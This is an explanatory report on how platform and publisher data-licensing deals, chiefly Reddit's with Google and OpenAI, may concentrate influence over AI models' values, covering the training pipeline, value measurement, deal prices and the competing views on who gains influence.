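# How platform data licensing deals concentrate influence over AI model values

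## What a data licence is and how text shapes a model

In the AI industry, a data licence is a contract that lets a developer use material another company hosts or owns, usually for payment. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, and developers long gathered most of that text from the open web without asking. Some of the companies whose sites they used now charge for access. Reddit, which hosts tens of thousands of forums run mostly by volunteers, has contracts with Google and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. News Corp and the Financial Times have also signed with OpenAI.

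Publishers such as News Corp commission or own what they print, while platforms such as Reddit host posts, comments and answers that their contributors write. Other people decide which of those contributions stay visible. If a model picks up judgements as well as facts from its training text, the people who run a few large forums may be shaping what chatbots tell everyone else. The extent of their influence depends on what happens to the text between the forum and the chatbot's answer, and the developer makes many of the decisions along the way.

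### From a comment to an answer

Suppose a woman asks on a Reddit forum whether to lend money to her brother, who never repaid the last loan. A stranger replies that she should refuse, because debts between relatives damage families. The reply is a judgement about loyalty and money rather than a fact that someone could look up.

The stranger gave Reddit permission to pass the text on by posting it. Under Reddit's user agreement, contributors keep ownership of what they write but grant the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence that it may extend to others, including for training AI models. A platform can therefore sell permission to use text it did not write, because it obtained that permission from the author through its terms of service. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) calls this an implicit data exchange, in which users get a free service in return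 for rights over their data. Of the 24 major deals the paper examines, 7 paid the people who created the material. Publishers, by contrast, normally buy or commission their articles and control the copyright.

Readers then vote the reply up or down, which affects how many others see it. Volunteer moderators write and enforce the rules of each forum, and Reddit's employees enforce a policy for the whole site. Both use software for much of this work. In the second half of 2025, by Reddit's count, users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments and moderators removed over 81 million. Automated tools handled 68.6% of those removals. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes a newer tool that judges whether a post violates the intent of a forum's rules. Moderators choose whether the tool flags the post or removes it.

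A developer can then obtain the reply by scraping, the automatic collection of web pages without a contract. A crawler is a program that requests pages much as a browser does and saves them. Developers can run their own crawlers or use ready-made copies from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to keep out, but crawlers can technically ignore it. Developers can instead use an API, a channel through which the platform supplies structured data to other software and decides who gets access and on what terms. Engadget's *Reddit is licensing its content to Google* reported that Reddit began charging for its API in 2023 and said the next year that non-commercial use would stay free. Reddit's user agreement prohibits scraping without written consent. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that from about late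 June 2024 Reddit's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers, although a request through one of Google's testing tools appeared to return a different file.

The developer decides whether to keep the reply, however it arrives. Most commercial developers publish little about this step. The fullest open account is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Its developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Rules about spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A quality filter, a program that decides which text is good enough, then scored each remaining document by how closely it resembled examples the developers had picked. Some of these examples came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain hard things simply. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), whose method the Olmo team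 followed, the researchers used the answer with the best vote score in each ELI5 thread, so votes on one forum helped set the standard for judging text from across the web. *Dolma* (2024) describes an earlier training collection with blunter rules. Its compilers dropped Reddit comments that were under 500 characters or had fewer than three votes, along with anything that users had deleted or moderators had removed.

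The developer also chooses how much of each kind of text to use. The Olmo team trained many small models on different mixtures and picked the mixture with the best predicted scores on tests such as mathematics, code and question answering. That choice sharply raised the share of science and software pages. The team also repeated the highest-scoring pages, up to seven times. Advice about brothers and loans would probably have become a smaller share of the text, though nobody set out to reduce it.

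The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives text in fragments called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the right prediction slightly more likely. The Olmo team's pretraining mix held about 5.9 trillion tokens, so a 200-token reply would be about one part in thirty billion. A single comment has little effect at that scale, but a habit that thousands of forum users share, such as telling strangers to cut off unreliable relatives, might influence the model.

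Reddit text also entered Olmo 3 as multiple-choice questions. For a later training stage of 100 billion tokens, the developers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite threads from academically relevant forums into such questions, which made up 5.9% of that stage's mix. This rewriting can preserve the facts in a thread, but it probably preserves less of the posters' tone and opinions.

Post-training is further training on selected examples, ratings and rules, and it sets how the model behaves with users. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Next comes preference optimisation, in which each example pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the other. A developer could easily make such a pair from a forum thread by taking two replies to the woman's question and treating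 the one with more votes as the chosen answer. The votes would come from forum users, but the developer would have decided to treat them as a measure of quality. It is unclear whether such pairs usually do much to shape a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets often express nearly the same values, and that training on them did little to change the positions a model had picked up during fine-tuning.

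Retrieval bypasses training. When someone asks a chatbot about lending to a brother, the system may search for relevant documents and add them to the question for the model to use and cite. The stranger's reply could then appear in the answer almost word for word. The developer decides which collections the system searches and how it ranks the results, and the user's wording affects what it finds. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state-media articles, measured how much state media the training collections contain and separately tested whether retrieving it influences answers.

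### What counts as a model's values

Here, a model's values are the judgements it tends to express or act on, including what it approves of, which sources it treats as reliable and which political positions it favours. This definition leaves open whether a model has convictions. Researchers infer values from a model's outputs, and their methods measure somewhat different things.

Opinion surveys are the simplest way to measure a model's values. The researcher gives a model multiple-choice questions from a public opinion poll and compares its answers with the public's. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and kept only those on which the majorities of two groups disagree. For US political parties, that left 200 questions. If *D* is the number of a model's answers that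 match the Democratic majority and *R* the number that match the Republican majority, the agreement score is *D* / (*D* + *R*). A model with 120 Democratic matches and 60 Republican matches scores 0.67, and a score of 0.5 means equal alignment with both parties. The measure is easy to repeat, but it hides disagreement within each group because it uses only the majority answer.

Stance classification lets a model answer in its own words. Bhatia and colleagues asked questions that call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and left out factual ones, such as those about the current rate of immigration. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics and had each model answer every question five times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The researchers took the average of these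 probabilities over all the questions on a topic as the model's value on that topic. Two of them checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

A model can change its answer when the wording changes, so one reply is weak evidence of a settled position. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses many answers to each question. It takes 239 policy statements from European websites that help voters compare parties, puts each statement in 72 versions, and samples 30 answers to every version, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A score near 1 or −1 means the model takes the same side almost every time, and a score near 0 means its answers are inconsistent.

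Researchers can test a model's leanings by giving it a task instead of survey questions. They might give it documents that contradict one another, ask for a summary, and record which documents the summary follows. Such tests can catch a leaning that surveys miss, because a model that picks the moderate option in a poll may still rely on one kind of source when it does a task.

### What a licence adds to scraping

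Developers can scrape much of the web for free, but they pay for licences partly for legal cover. *Reddit Sells Your Posts to Train AI. How to Make It Stop*, an article by Saltman on the website of a firm that sells software for deleting posts, reports that Reddit has sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the AI search company Perplexity over unlicensed use of its content. A licence removes that risk, at least from the platform, for the material and uses it covers.

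The text is also fresher and easier to use. Google's announcement of its contract, *An expanded partnership with Reddit*, describes real-time access to Reddit's content. A scraped copy does not update after the day of capture, and the web text behind Olmo 3 stops at the end of 2024. Search Engine Journal explained structured data as data already sorted into its component parts. On a scraped page, the reply about the brother sits among menus, advertisements and other people's replies, and software has to infer where it begins. An API can deliver the reply's text, date and score as separate fields, with a pointer to the comment it answers. Google also expected "enhanced signals" from the deal but did not list them. Reddit's own records could include changes in votes, edits, deletions and moderators' removals, much of which a page saved on a single day cannot show.

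Oderinwale and Kazlauskas distinguish a dataset, which is a fixed collection of records, from a stream, which is a continuing feed that buyers pay for by access. Most licences in their survey are non-exclusive, so a platform can sell the same comments to several developers at once.

When Google announced its partnership with Reddit, it said the deal did not change its use of publicly available, crawlable content, including for training. If Google would have trained on the forums anyway, the licence affected how fresh and well labelled the text was more than whose opinions were included. The contract matters much more for a developer that respects Reddit's ban on scraping, because without one it cannot collect new text from the site itself.

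Licences can also grant different rights. A training right lets the developer copy text and adjust a model's weights to it. A display right lets the developer show the text, or a summary of it, in answers. In a joint statement about their agreement (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI and Reddit described showing Reddit content in ChatGPT, especially on recent topics, and did not mention training. Counts and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *Sam Altman, leader of OpenAI and one of Reddit’s largest investors* that the deal allows both training and display. They also reported that, according to Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, typical terms can govern how long a summary may appear in search results and whether the buyer must show Reddit's branding.

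The difference between displaying a reply and training on it matters if the stranger later deletes it. Reddit's policy bars licensees from using deleted posts and comments, as Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reported, so a developer with a display right has to stop showing the reply. A model that has already trained on it keeps whatever small effect it had, and Saltman points out that deleting a post does not remove scrapers' copies either. Display is also better for the chatbot's users, because a link lets them judge the source for themselves, whereas models typically cite nothing for what they learned in training. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes this point about government propaganda.

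### Intended influence and side effects

A moderator who removes a rude reply from a family forum is probably thinking about the forum. If many moderators do this and a developer trains a model on the remaining text, the model may become more polite without anyone intending it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, use the term "institutional influence" for influence over how training data is created, which doesn't require control over the developer. They study governments. A state that directs newspapers to sway its own citizens also changes the text that models later learn from. In the DeepLearning.AI article's interpretation, the study assumes that this effect on models is accidental.

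This influence could also become deliberate. Waight and colleagues conclude that states and other powerful institutions now have a stronger incentive to use media control to shape what models produce. On a forum, a company might plant praise for its products, or a political group might take over moderation in the hope that chatbots will repeat its line. The comparison with governments is loose, since a government may control most of a country's press, while a moderator runs one forum that any user can leave.

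Experiments on a model can show that text from some source changed its answers, but not whether anyone intended the change, because planted and sincere comments pass through the same filters and training. Establishing intent requires evidence about people, such as coordinated accounts, payments or internal messages.

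## What has been sold, to whom and for how much

Reddit has the best-documented licences of any discussion platform, partly because it signed the first just before going public and had to describe them to investors. On the day it filed for its share offering in February 2024, it announced a contract with Google worth $60 million a year, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). OpenAI signed a few months later, but neither company has announced the price. CJR cites an estimate of about $70 million a year, while Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it’s in talks with Google, OpenAI* puts both contracts at $60 million.

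Reddit's share-offering documents gave a total of $203 million for its data licences. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) says Reddit had "banked" this money by early 2024 and that none of it went to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Reddit cannot have received it by then, because it books licence fees under "other revenue", which came to only $15.2 million in all of 2023, $114.7 million in 2024 and $140.0 million in 2025 (Reddit, 2026). The $203 million must be what the contracts were due to pay over their full terms. The timing does not affect the paper's point about the volunteers.

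At the end of 2025, Reddit expected another $143.7 million from long-term contracts, mainly content licences, with $118.9 million due in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027. Two contracts at $60 million a year would bring in $120 million, close to the 2026 figure, so the lower price for the OpenAI deal fits the accounts slightly better. This is weak evidence, since Reddit may have smaller licensees and a contract may end partway through the year. The drop in 2027 suggests that most of the existing contracts end by early that year.

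Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) gives other revenue of $43 million for the second quarter of 2026 and $48 million for the third. Subtracting advertising from the first-quarter total listed by OpenCapital, a financial data site, leaves about $38 million for the first. Over the nine months, other revenue was roughly $129 million out of $2.36 billion, or 5.5%. Licensing's share is probably a little lower, because other revenue also includes premium subscriptions and similar items. If Reddit earns the $118.9 million evenly over the year, those contracts account for just under 4%. Other revenue's share has been shrinking because advertising has grown faster. It was 8.8% of the total in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025.

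A company that earns about 95% of its revenue from advertisers has little financial reason to moderate its forums to suit AI developers, but this argument is weaker for profit than for revenue. Rob Kelly, a podcaster who keeps a list of AI licences and once ran a magazine company's licensing business, calls this kind of income "gravy, highly profitable" in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). He was talking about publishers, but the same is probably true for a platform that already has the text. Reddit's net income in the third quarter was $283 million, so $48 million earned at almost no cost would be a noticeable part of it.

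### The Google renewal

Reddit has been seeking different terms since at least September 2025, when Bloomberg reported early talks with Google and OpenAI. Its existing contract with Google reportedly pays a fixed sum each year. According to CJR, Reddit wanted a price that would rise as its posts became more important to AI answers. It also wanted Google to encourage Google users to post on Reddit's forums, which would produce more text for Google to license.

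The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access to its content for AI, according to *谷歌与出版商关系生变* (2026), a version of the story on the Chinese financial site 金融界. AI answers were reducing clicks through to other sites, and Reddit's executives were asking what they still gained from supplying Google. The companies' contract was close to expiry, and they were discussing a renewal.

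Reddit announced no new licence with its results on 30 July, and its shares fell 21% the next day. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributes the fall to investors' disappointment about licensing. EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* stresses Reddit's dispute with Google and its loss of visitors from Google's search engine. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, said the company was "talking to our partners". Huffman, the chief executive, declined to comment on new agreements but called data licensing "an expanding marketplace" that went beyond Google and OpenAI.

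Visits from search engines then fell further, by more than a million a week on average in October, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Reddit warned that it could lose a low-double-digit percentage of its 130 million daily users by the end of the year. Huffman's leading explanation was Google's own AI answers. In the negotiation, Reddit has less to lose by leaving Google if Google is sending fewer people anyway, and logged-in and app users already account for more than 80% of what it earns from its audience. But Google's crawler collects pages for both search and AI, so blocking it would also remove Reddit from ordinary search results and lose the search visitors it still has. In some countries, Reddit plans to test a version that only logged-in users can see, which would give it more control over its data.

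As far as public reports show, the talks were still open in early December 2026. Neither company had announced a renewal or a break.

### Other platforms

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has licensed its content to Google and OpenAI. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com and the blogging site Tumblr, has made deals with OpenAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Jia and colleagues list these deals without prices, but they report that Yelp, which hosts customers' reviews of local businesses, sold Perplexity access for $25 million in 2024. Yelp has since also signed with OpenAI.

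Other platforms supply data to AI models within their own corporate group. X, formerly Twitter, provides posts for training Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which merged with X in 2025. X has also sold API access to outsiders, for which Jia and colleagues record a price of $2.5 million a year from 2023. Meta trains its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Jia and colleagues also list Pinterest as the recipient of its own users' images.

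Platform companies that build their own models need no contract with an outside developer, so their influence is easy to miss in a survey of deals. Their influence may well be stronger than Reddit's. Meta's managers set the rules for what people may post on Facebook and also decide how Meta's models use those posts, whereas Reddit has no known control over what Google does with its data after delivery.

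### Publishers

OpenAI signed most of the early deals with news publishers. In 2023 the Associated Press agreed to a two-year deal for a flat fee, and the German group Axel Springer followed for more than $20 million. In 2024 News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed for $250 million over five years. That is the largest publisher deal with a known price, but its $50 million a year is less than Google reportedly pays Reddit. The Financial Times, Le Monde, The Guardian, The Atlantic and Condé Nast also licensed content to OpenAI at undisclosed prices.

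The New York Times sued OpenAI at the end of 2023. It already had a $100 million deal with Google, and Kelly thinks it went to court quickly because it knew what its content was worth. It licensed content to Amazon in 2025. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha also began with a lawsuit, then settled with OpenAI in 2026 by signing a commercial agreement.

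Meta became a major buyer in December 2025, when it signed seven multi-year deals with publishers including CNN, Fox News, USA Today and People Inc. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) quotes People Inc.'s chief innovation officer calling its contract an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". In March 2026, News Corp signed a three-year contract with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. If Meta pays the maximum, News Corp will earn about $100 million a year from licensing to two developers.

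The Condé Nast deal came to light in November 2026. Neither company had announced it, so a researcher relying on press releases would have missed it. Roger Lynch, then Condé Nast's chief executive, told staff about it before he left, at an internal meeting attended by about 5,000 people, and two people familiar with the matter told Davies.

The deals below are those for written material with the clearest reported prices.

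| Seller | Buyer | Year | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | 2024 | $60m a year | CJR |
| Reddit | OpenAI | 2024 | $60m to $70m a year | Sherwood News, CJR |
| News Corp | OpenAI | 2024 | $250m over five years | The Media Copilot |
| News Corp | Meta | 2026 | up to $50m a year for three years | Davies |
| Taylor & Francis | undisclosed | 2024 | $65m | Jia and colleagues |
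| Wiley | a large technology company | 2024 | $44m | Jia and colleagues |
| Yelp | Perplexity | 2024 | $25m | Jia and colleagues |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | 2023 | over $20m | Jia and colleagues |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | 2024 | $10m | Jia and colleagues |

Most of these payments are fixed, so the seller earns nothing extra when a model relies heavily on its content. By contrast, Amazon pays Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, according to how much its Nova model and Alexa assistant use Reach's content. A publisher paid by usage has a reason to write what an AI system is likely to pick up, and Reddit's proposed pricing would give it a similar incentive. Usage-based payment therefore seems more likely to change content than the flat fees of 2024.

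Tobitt notes that Google did not mention licensing when it announced its publisher deals in December 2025, and presented them as extensions of existing commercial partnerships, most of which fall under a scheme called Google News Showcase. It is debatable whether these deals belong in a list of data licences.

### From training to display

The rights that developers buy have been changing. Kelly, who has logged 99 deals, finds that the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026 he estimated that training was the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of deals, with retrieval catching up. This is consistent with Tobitt's tracker of news deals, in which contracts commonly let a chatbot draw on articles as references when it answers a user's question.

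Kelly's two figures measure slightly different things. A contract can include training rights without emphasizing them, so the share of deals that allow training may have fallen much less than the difference between the figures. He also doesn't think developers have run out of text to train on. The direction of change is believable, partly because sellers now ask for terms that only make sense when a chatbot displays their material. Yelp's contract with OpenAI includes a button that lets a user request a quote from, say, a plumber, and turns the answer into a customer lead. Wong has said that Reddit's executives want chatbots to show when an answer comes from Reddit and to send people to the site.

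The Meta deals are harder to classify and may well cover both training and retrieval. Davies says their purpose is to incorporate publishers' content into Llama, Meta's language model, which sounds like training. She also connects them to the expansion of Meta's assistant Muse into new countries, where users' questions about local news and politics would call for retrieval.

If the shift continues, a platform will have less influence through a model's weights and more through what the system fetches for each question. The second kind of influence is easier to end because it can stop when the display right expires.

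### Counting the deals

In the fullest published count, Jia and colleagues found 73 publicly disclosed deals, dated from 2016 to 2025. They recorded the buyer, seller, kind of data and price, and marked whether public sources confirmed each one. News accounts for 26 deals, images for 16, academic material for 15, user-generated content for 14, and audio and health data for the remaining two.

Public sources give prices for only 16 of the 73 deals, totalling $677.3 million. Only six deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material. These cover stock photographs, voice recordings, music, books and two groups of news publishers, and none involves a discussion forum. A promise to share revenue may also produce no payments. As far as Kelly knew, ProRata, an AI company that signed up more than 500 news publishers on revenue-sharing terms, had not paid them by September 2026.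 Jia and colleagues blame this pattern on sellers' stronger bargaining position and on lost records of who created what, and propose a new kind of data exchange to remedy it.

OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of the 73 entries, Google in 6 and Perplexity in 3, which together make up 45% of the list. OpenAI's share is larger among the entries for written material than in the list as a whole.

| Buyer | All entries (73) | News (26) | Users' writing and code (11) |
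|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 24 (33%) | 17 (65%) | 5 (45%) |
| Google | 6 (8%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (18%) |
| Perplexity | 3 (4%) | 1 (4%) | 1 (9%) |

The last column leaves out three audio deals that Jia and colleagues class as user-generated content.

The figures need some corrections, though none changes the overall pattern much. Jia and colleagues' summary gives 8 undisclosed buyers, but their full list has 10. If all 10 were OpenAI, it would have 34 of the 73 deals, or 47%, so its true share of the list is between a third and just under half. Four entries are legal disputes rather than agreements, and two of those involve OpenAI, one over code from GitHub and the other with The New York Times. Without the four, OpenAI has 22 of 69 deals, or 32%. Google's total includes two partnerships from 2016 and 2017 that are unrelated to chatbots, in which its subsidiary DeepMind worked with British hospitals.

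A bigger problem is that the list stops before Meta's spending. Adding Meta's seven deals from December 2025, plus News Corp and Condé Nast, would bring the news entries to 35 and cut OpenAI's share from 65% to 49%. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI and others have also signed new deals. Still, the news market now has at least two large buyers and is less concentrated than the 2025 figures suggest.

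A count also gives every contract the same weight. News Corp's $250 million contract is one entry, as is Wiley's licence to a small company called Potato. Automattic's agreements fill four rows because the list has a separate row for each pairing of its two sites and two buyers, and the picture library Shutterstock appears eight times. Measuring by money helps a little. OpenAI's contracts make up at least $295 million, or 44%, of the disclosed total, but most of that is the News Corp contract. The total also combines sums for different periods, such as five years of payments to News Corp and one year to Reddit. With 57 prices missing, nobody can calculate a reliable market share by value.

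A licence's price is a poor guide to influence because it doesn't show how the developer uses the data. One developer might pay $60 million mainly for fresh posts to show in search answers and give them little weight in training, while another might scrape an archive for free and train on it several times. Having many suppliers may also reduce the influence of each. OpenAI has licences with more than a dozen news groups whose politics differ, so no single editor is likely to dominate what its models learn from licensed news. But Reddit is harder to replace because few other sites hold as much advice and argument from ordinary people.

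### Ownership ties

Some buyers and sellers have owners in common. In *Reddit’s reported $60 million data deal with Google may be the answer*, Robison (2024) reported in February that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held 8.7% of Reddit, a stake potentially worth about $435 million. She wondered whether OpenAI might use the connection to get its own data deal, and OpenAI signed one within three months. OpenAI's announcement disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal. It is unclear how much of the stake he still holds.

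The stake gave Altman a personal interest in Reddit's success while he ran OpenAI, one of its customers. That could have affected whether OpenAI signed or how much it agreed to pay. The stake is a less convincing explanation for the values of OpenAI's models, since a shareholder gains from the fee however the developer uses the posts.

Microsoft owns GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, and has invested heavily in OpenAI. Two sellers are also connected through Advance, the family business that owns Condé Nast and was Reddit's largest shareholder when Reddit sold shares to the public in 2024. Condé Nast, a magazine group, licenses content to OpenAI and Meta. These ties give less control than Meta has over Facebook posts or Musk has over posts on X.

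### Terms that remain secret

The contracts are private, and the undisclosed terms, including any on exclusivity, are the ones that matter most for influence. Reddit sells to both Google and OpenAI, and News Corp to both OpenAI and Meta, so none of these buyers can have sole rights to all of a seller's content. A contract could still give one buyer sole rights to something narrower, such as the fastest feed or a particular use. On Reddit's earnings call in April 2026, executives gave little detail about exclusivity or the economics of licensing, according to MarketBeat (2026), an investor site.

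No public document lists the data fields a platform delivers either, so the "enhanced signals" Google expected from Reddit remain undefined. If they include moderators' removals, a developer could train a model to predict what Reddit's moderators would reject, then use it to filter text from the rest of the web by those moderators' standards.

No public document gives a platform or publisher a say over how its text is used in training. The known conditions concern presentation and deletion. Anyone seeking influence would gain more from a right to object to a filter, set the weight of a source or review a model's answers on some subject than from a higher fee. If a seller has obtained such a right, neither side has announced it.

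## The main views on who gains influence

A platform might influence a model through the text it supplies, even without a contractual right to direct training. People disagree about whether this happens and whether selling the text makes any difference. Most came to the subject through competition law, copyright or writers' pay, and only a few discuss model values directly, so some positions have to be pieced together from arguments about other subjects.

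### Platforms and moderators as gatekeepers

CJR reported that the moderators of r/LosAngeles, Reddit's forum for the city, banned links to the Los Angeles Times in February 2025 during a controversy over the paper's editorial direction. Neither the newspaper's readers nor ChatGPT's users chose these moderators. The ban may also affect what a chatbot tells people about Los Angeles if its developer trains on the forum or the chatbot searches it for local news. On the gatekeeper view, data licences extend the reach of many such decisions and so give platform owners and moderators unelected influence over model values.

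The argument has four premises, and any of them could be false:

1. **Source text shapes values.** This is false if post-training reliably overrides whatever a model picked up earlier, and if retrieved text doesn't affect its judgements.
2. **Developers favour licensed text over other text.** This is false if a licensed comment gets no more weight in training, and no better place in search results, than a scraped one.
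3. **A few companies control the licensed text.** This is false if a developer can easily replace any one supplier with similar text from elsewhere.
4. **Contributors have no say.** This is false if contributors can withhold their work, influence the terms of sale or replace the people who set them.

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument in this form, but several writers defend parts of it. The first premise draws on Waight and colleagues' work on state media. Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, warns that models trained mostly on professional and corporate content "reflect the biases and priorities of those sources". He expects a few large owners to control the supply of content, because independent journalists and small community forums can't negotiate with AI companies on their own.

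Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, comes closest to treating licences as a way of governing. Radsch, who directs the journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, a US anti-monopoly group, calls licensing "a form of private governance" because the contracts settle who may use data, for what purpose and by what technical means, without a court or regulator. She is mainly concerned with Google, Microsoft, Meta and other dominant technology companies, which she thinks use licences to control outside material without buying its owners. Her paper supports the claim that few companies control the text, but it places most of the power with the buyers of licences.

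A more partisan version of this argument is aimed at volunteers. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, complained that "an army of left-wing activists" maintained Wikipedia's biographies and that Wikipedia had become a trusted source for training AI. White (2025), a technology writer, reproduced his post to answer it. Pasha Kamyshev makes a similar complaint about Reddit in the Blaze Media opinion article *Trump and Elon want TRUTH online. AI feeds on bias*, and warns against spending trillions of dollars to create an "eternal Redditor". He also thinks communities of unpaid volunteers are cheap to capture, since anyone with a little money could pay a person to post full-time.

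Other critics want the platform's owner to intervene more. Calcalist's *Reddit is a major resource for AI training* describes a report that Reddit ignored pleas from Jewish moderators to curb antisemitic abuse in their forums. It also describes fears that Gemini and ChatGPT are absorbing the abuse. Sacks thinks volunteers have too much power, but these moderators didn't have enough to curb the abuse without the company's help.

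If volunteers shape AI models, politicians have a new reason to pressure those volunteers. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes Republican members of Congress demanding the names of Wikipedia's volunteer arbitrators and attacking its rules on which sources count as reliable.

Wikipedia is a poor example of what licences do, though, because developers can train on it for free. Sacks's objection therefore doesn't depend on licensing deals. Kamyshev relies on citations, which are weak evidence about training because they mostly reflect retrieval. He points to a ranking of the sites that AI answers cite, which Reddit leads at 40%, and infers that models get much of their outside information from Reddit.

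The claim that a few companies control the text is also ambiguous, since it could refer to who can buy the text or to what it says. Reddit's executives control sales, while contributors, voters and moderators determine most of the content. Executives may change a developer's model by refusing to sell to that developer, but they can't easily make the people on r/LosAngeles more conservative. Moderators can change their forums but have no part in the contracts. Meta's managers have power over both sales and content at Facebook. For Reddit, the argument works only if thousands of separate moderators favor similar views, or if the company steers them.

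Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, presents the site as one where the crowd decides, without editors. In a Semafor interview described in PPC Land's *Reddit sues Anthropic as Huffman claims a third of OpenAI's training set*, he said the founders had wanted an alternative to media in which editors decide the agenda. He also said Reddit couldn't ban posts that users write with AI, and that its communities were rejecting them anyway, which they do by downvoting. A defender of the gatekeeper view could reply that the company chose to leave the matter to votes, and that forum voters may be no more representative of chatbot users than moderators are.

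### Developers have the last word

White replied to Sacks that no one is forcing AI companies to train on Wikipedia. The developer view extends that reply to every source. It holds that the developer is responsible for the model's values because it controls every step from choosing text to post-training, and that one platform among thousands of sources hardly matters, with or without a contract.

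This view is easiest to reconstruct from two separate arguments. One is that values come from post-training. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models set out how each company wants its models to behave, which suggests that both think developers can choose a model's values. The Trump administration makes a similar assumption. Under its AI Action Plan, as quoted by Blaze Media, the government would contract only with developers who ensure that their models are objective and "free from top-down ideological bias". The administration distrusts developers but still holds them responsible for a model's politics, even though its own adviser blamed Wikipedia's editors.

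The other argument, that one source hardly matters, comes from the dispute over copyright. Matthew Sag, a law professor, writes that the marginal contribution of any single book or social media post to a model is "approximately zero". He and a colleague calculated that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train its Llama 3 model. At that rate, the newspaper produces about 47 million tokens a year, or 0.0003% of that training data. The Data Leverage Blog quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as similarly claiming that the "individual work of most creators isn't valuable enough for it to matter".

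These figures leave the question of a platform's influence largely open. Sag says that training data is valuable in aggregate, and Reddit sells its data in aggregate. He is also discussing whether developers could license enough text to build a capable model, not how the text affects a model's judgements. For example, a forum archive might barely raise a model's mathematics score but still make the model quicker to advise people to leave their partners.

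Even when a source hardly matters, developers have reasons to pay for it that are unrelated to values. One is legal protection, which Sag thinks matters more for retrieval than for training, because a chatbot may quote at length from the articles it fetches. Another is that scraping programs break when a site changes its design.

Kamyshev rejects the idea that removing post-training would reveal an unbiased model. He accepts that developers can push a model to the left, but he thinks they will find it very hard to make one more objective, because post-training can't supply accurate facts that the training text lacks. His argument is stronger for facts than for values, since a developer can train a model to be more even-handed about immigration without giving it any new information.

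Retrieval is a harder case for the developer view, because the chatbot may repeat judgements from a thread directly. A developer can still tell the model to treat such material sceptically or stop searching the site, so in principle it keeps final control. It is less clear whether the developer exercises that control over millions of searches.

Even if the developer view is entirely right, most of the influence still belongs to the few people who post-train the most popular models, and the public didn't elect them either.

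### Consent, payment and better sources

Huffman says that for companies that want Reddit's text, "commercial use requires commercial terms". PPC Land reported that he described an industry built around laundering data and accused people of "using it to enrich themselves and lying about it". He also said that Reddit still supplies universities and is open to supporting projects run for public benefit. Rights holders start from the same complaint. They argue that developers have shown they will use other people's work anyway, so the realistic alternative to a licence is that developers take the work without asking.

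*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) sets out the case for licences before proposing its own scheme. Developers get lawful access to reliable, higher-quality data and face less legal risk, while publishers get paid and keep some control. Publishers fear that, without licences, chatbots will take their readers as well as their text. The New York Times argued in its suit against OpenAI that AI summaries could "obviate the need" to pay for the newspaper. If readers stop paying, publishers would have less money for the reporting that both people and models rely on.

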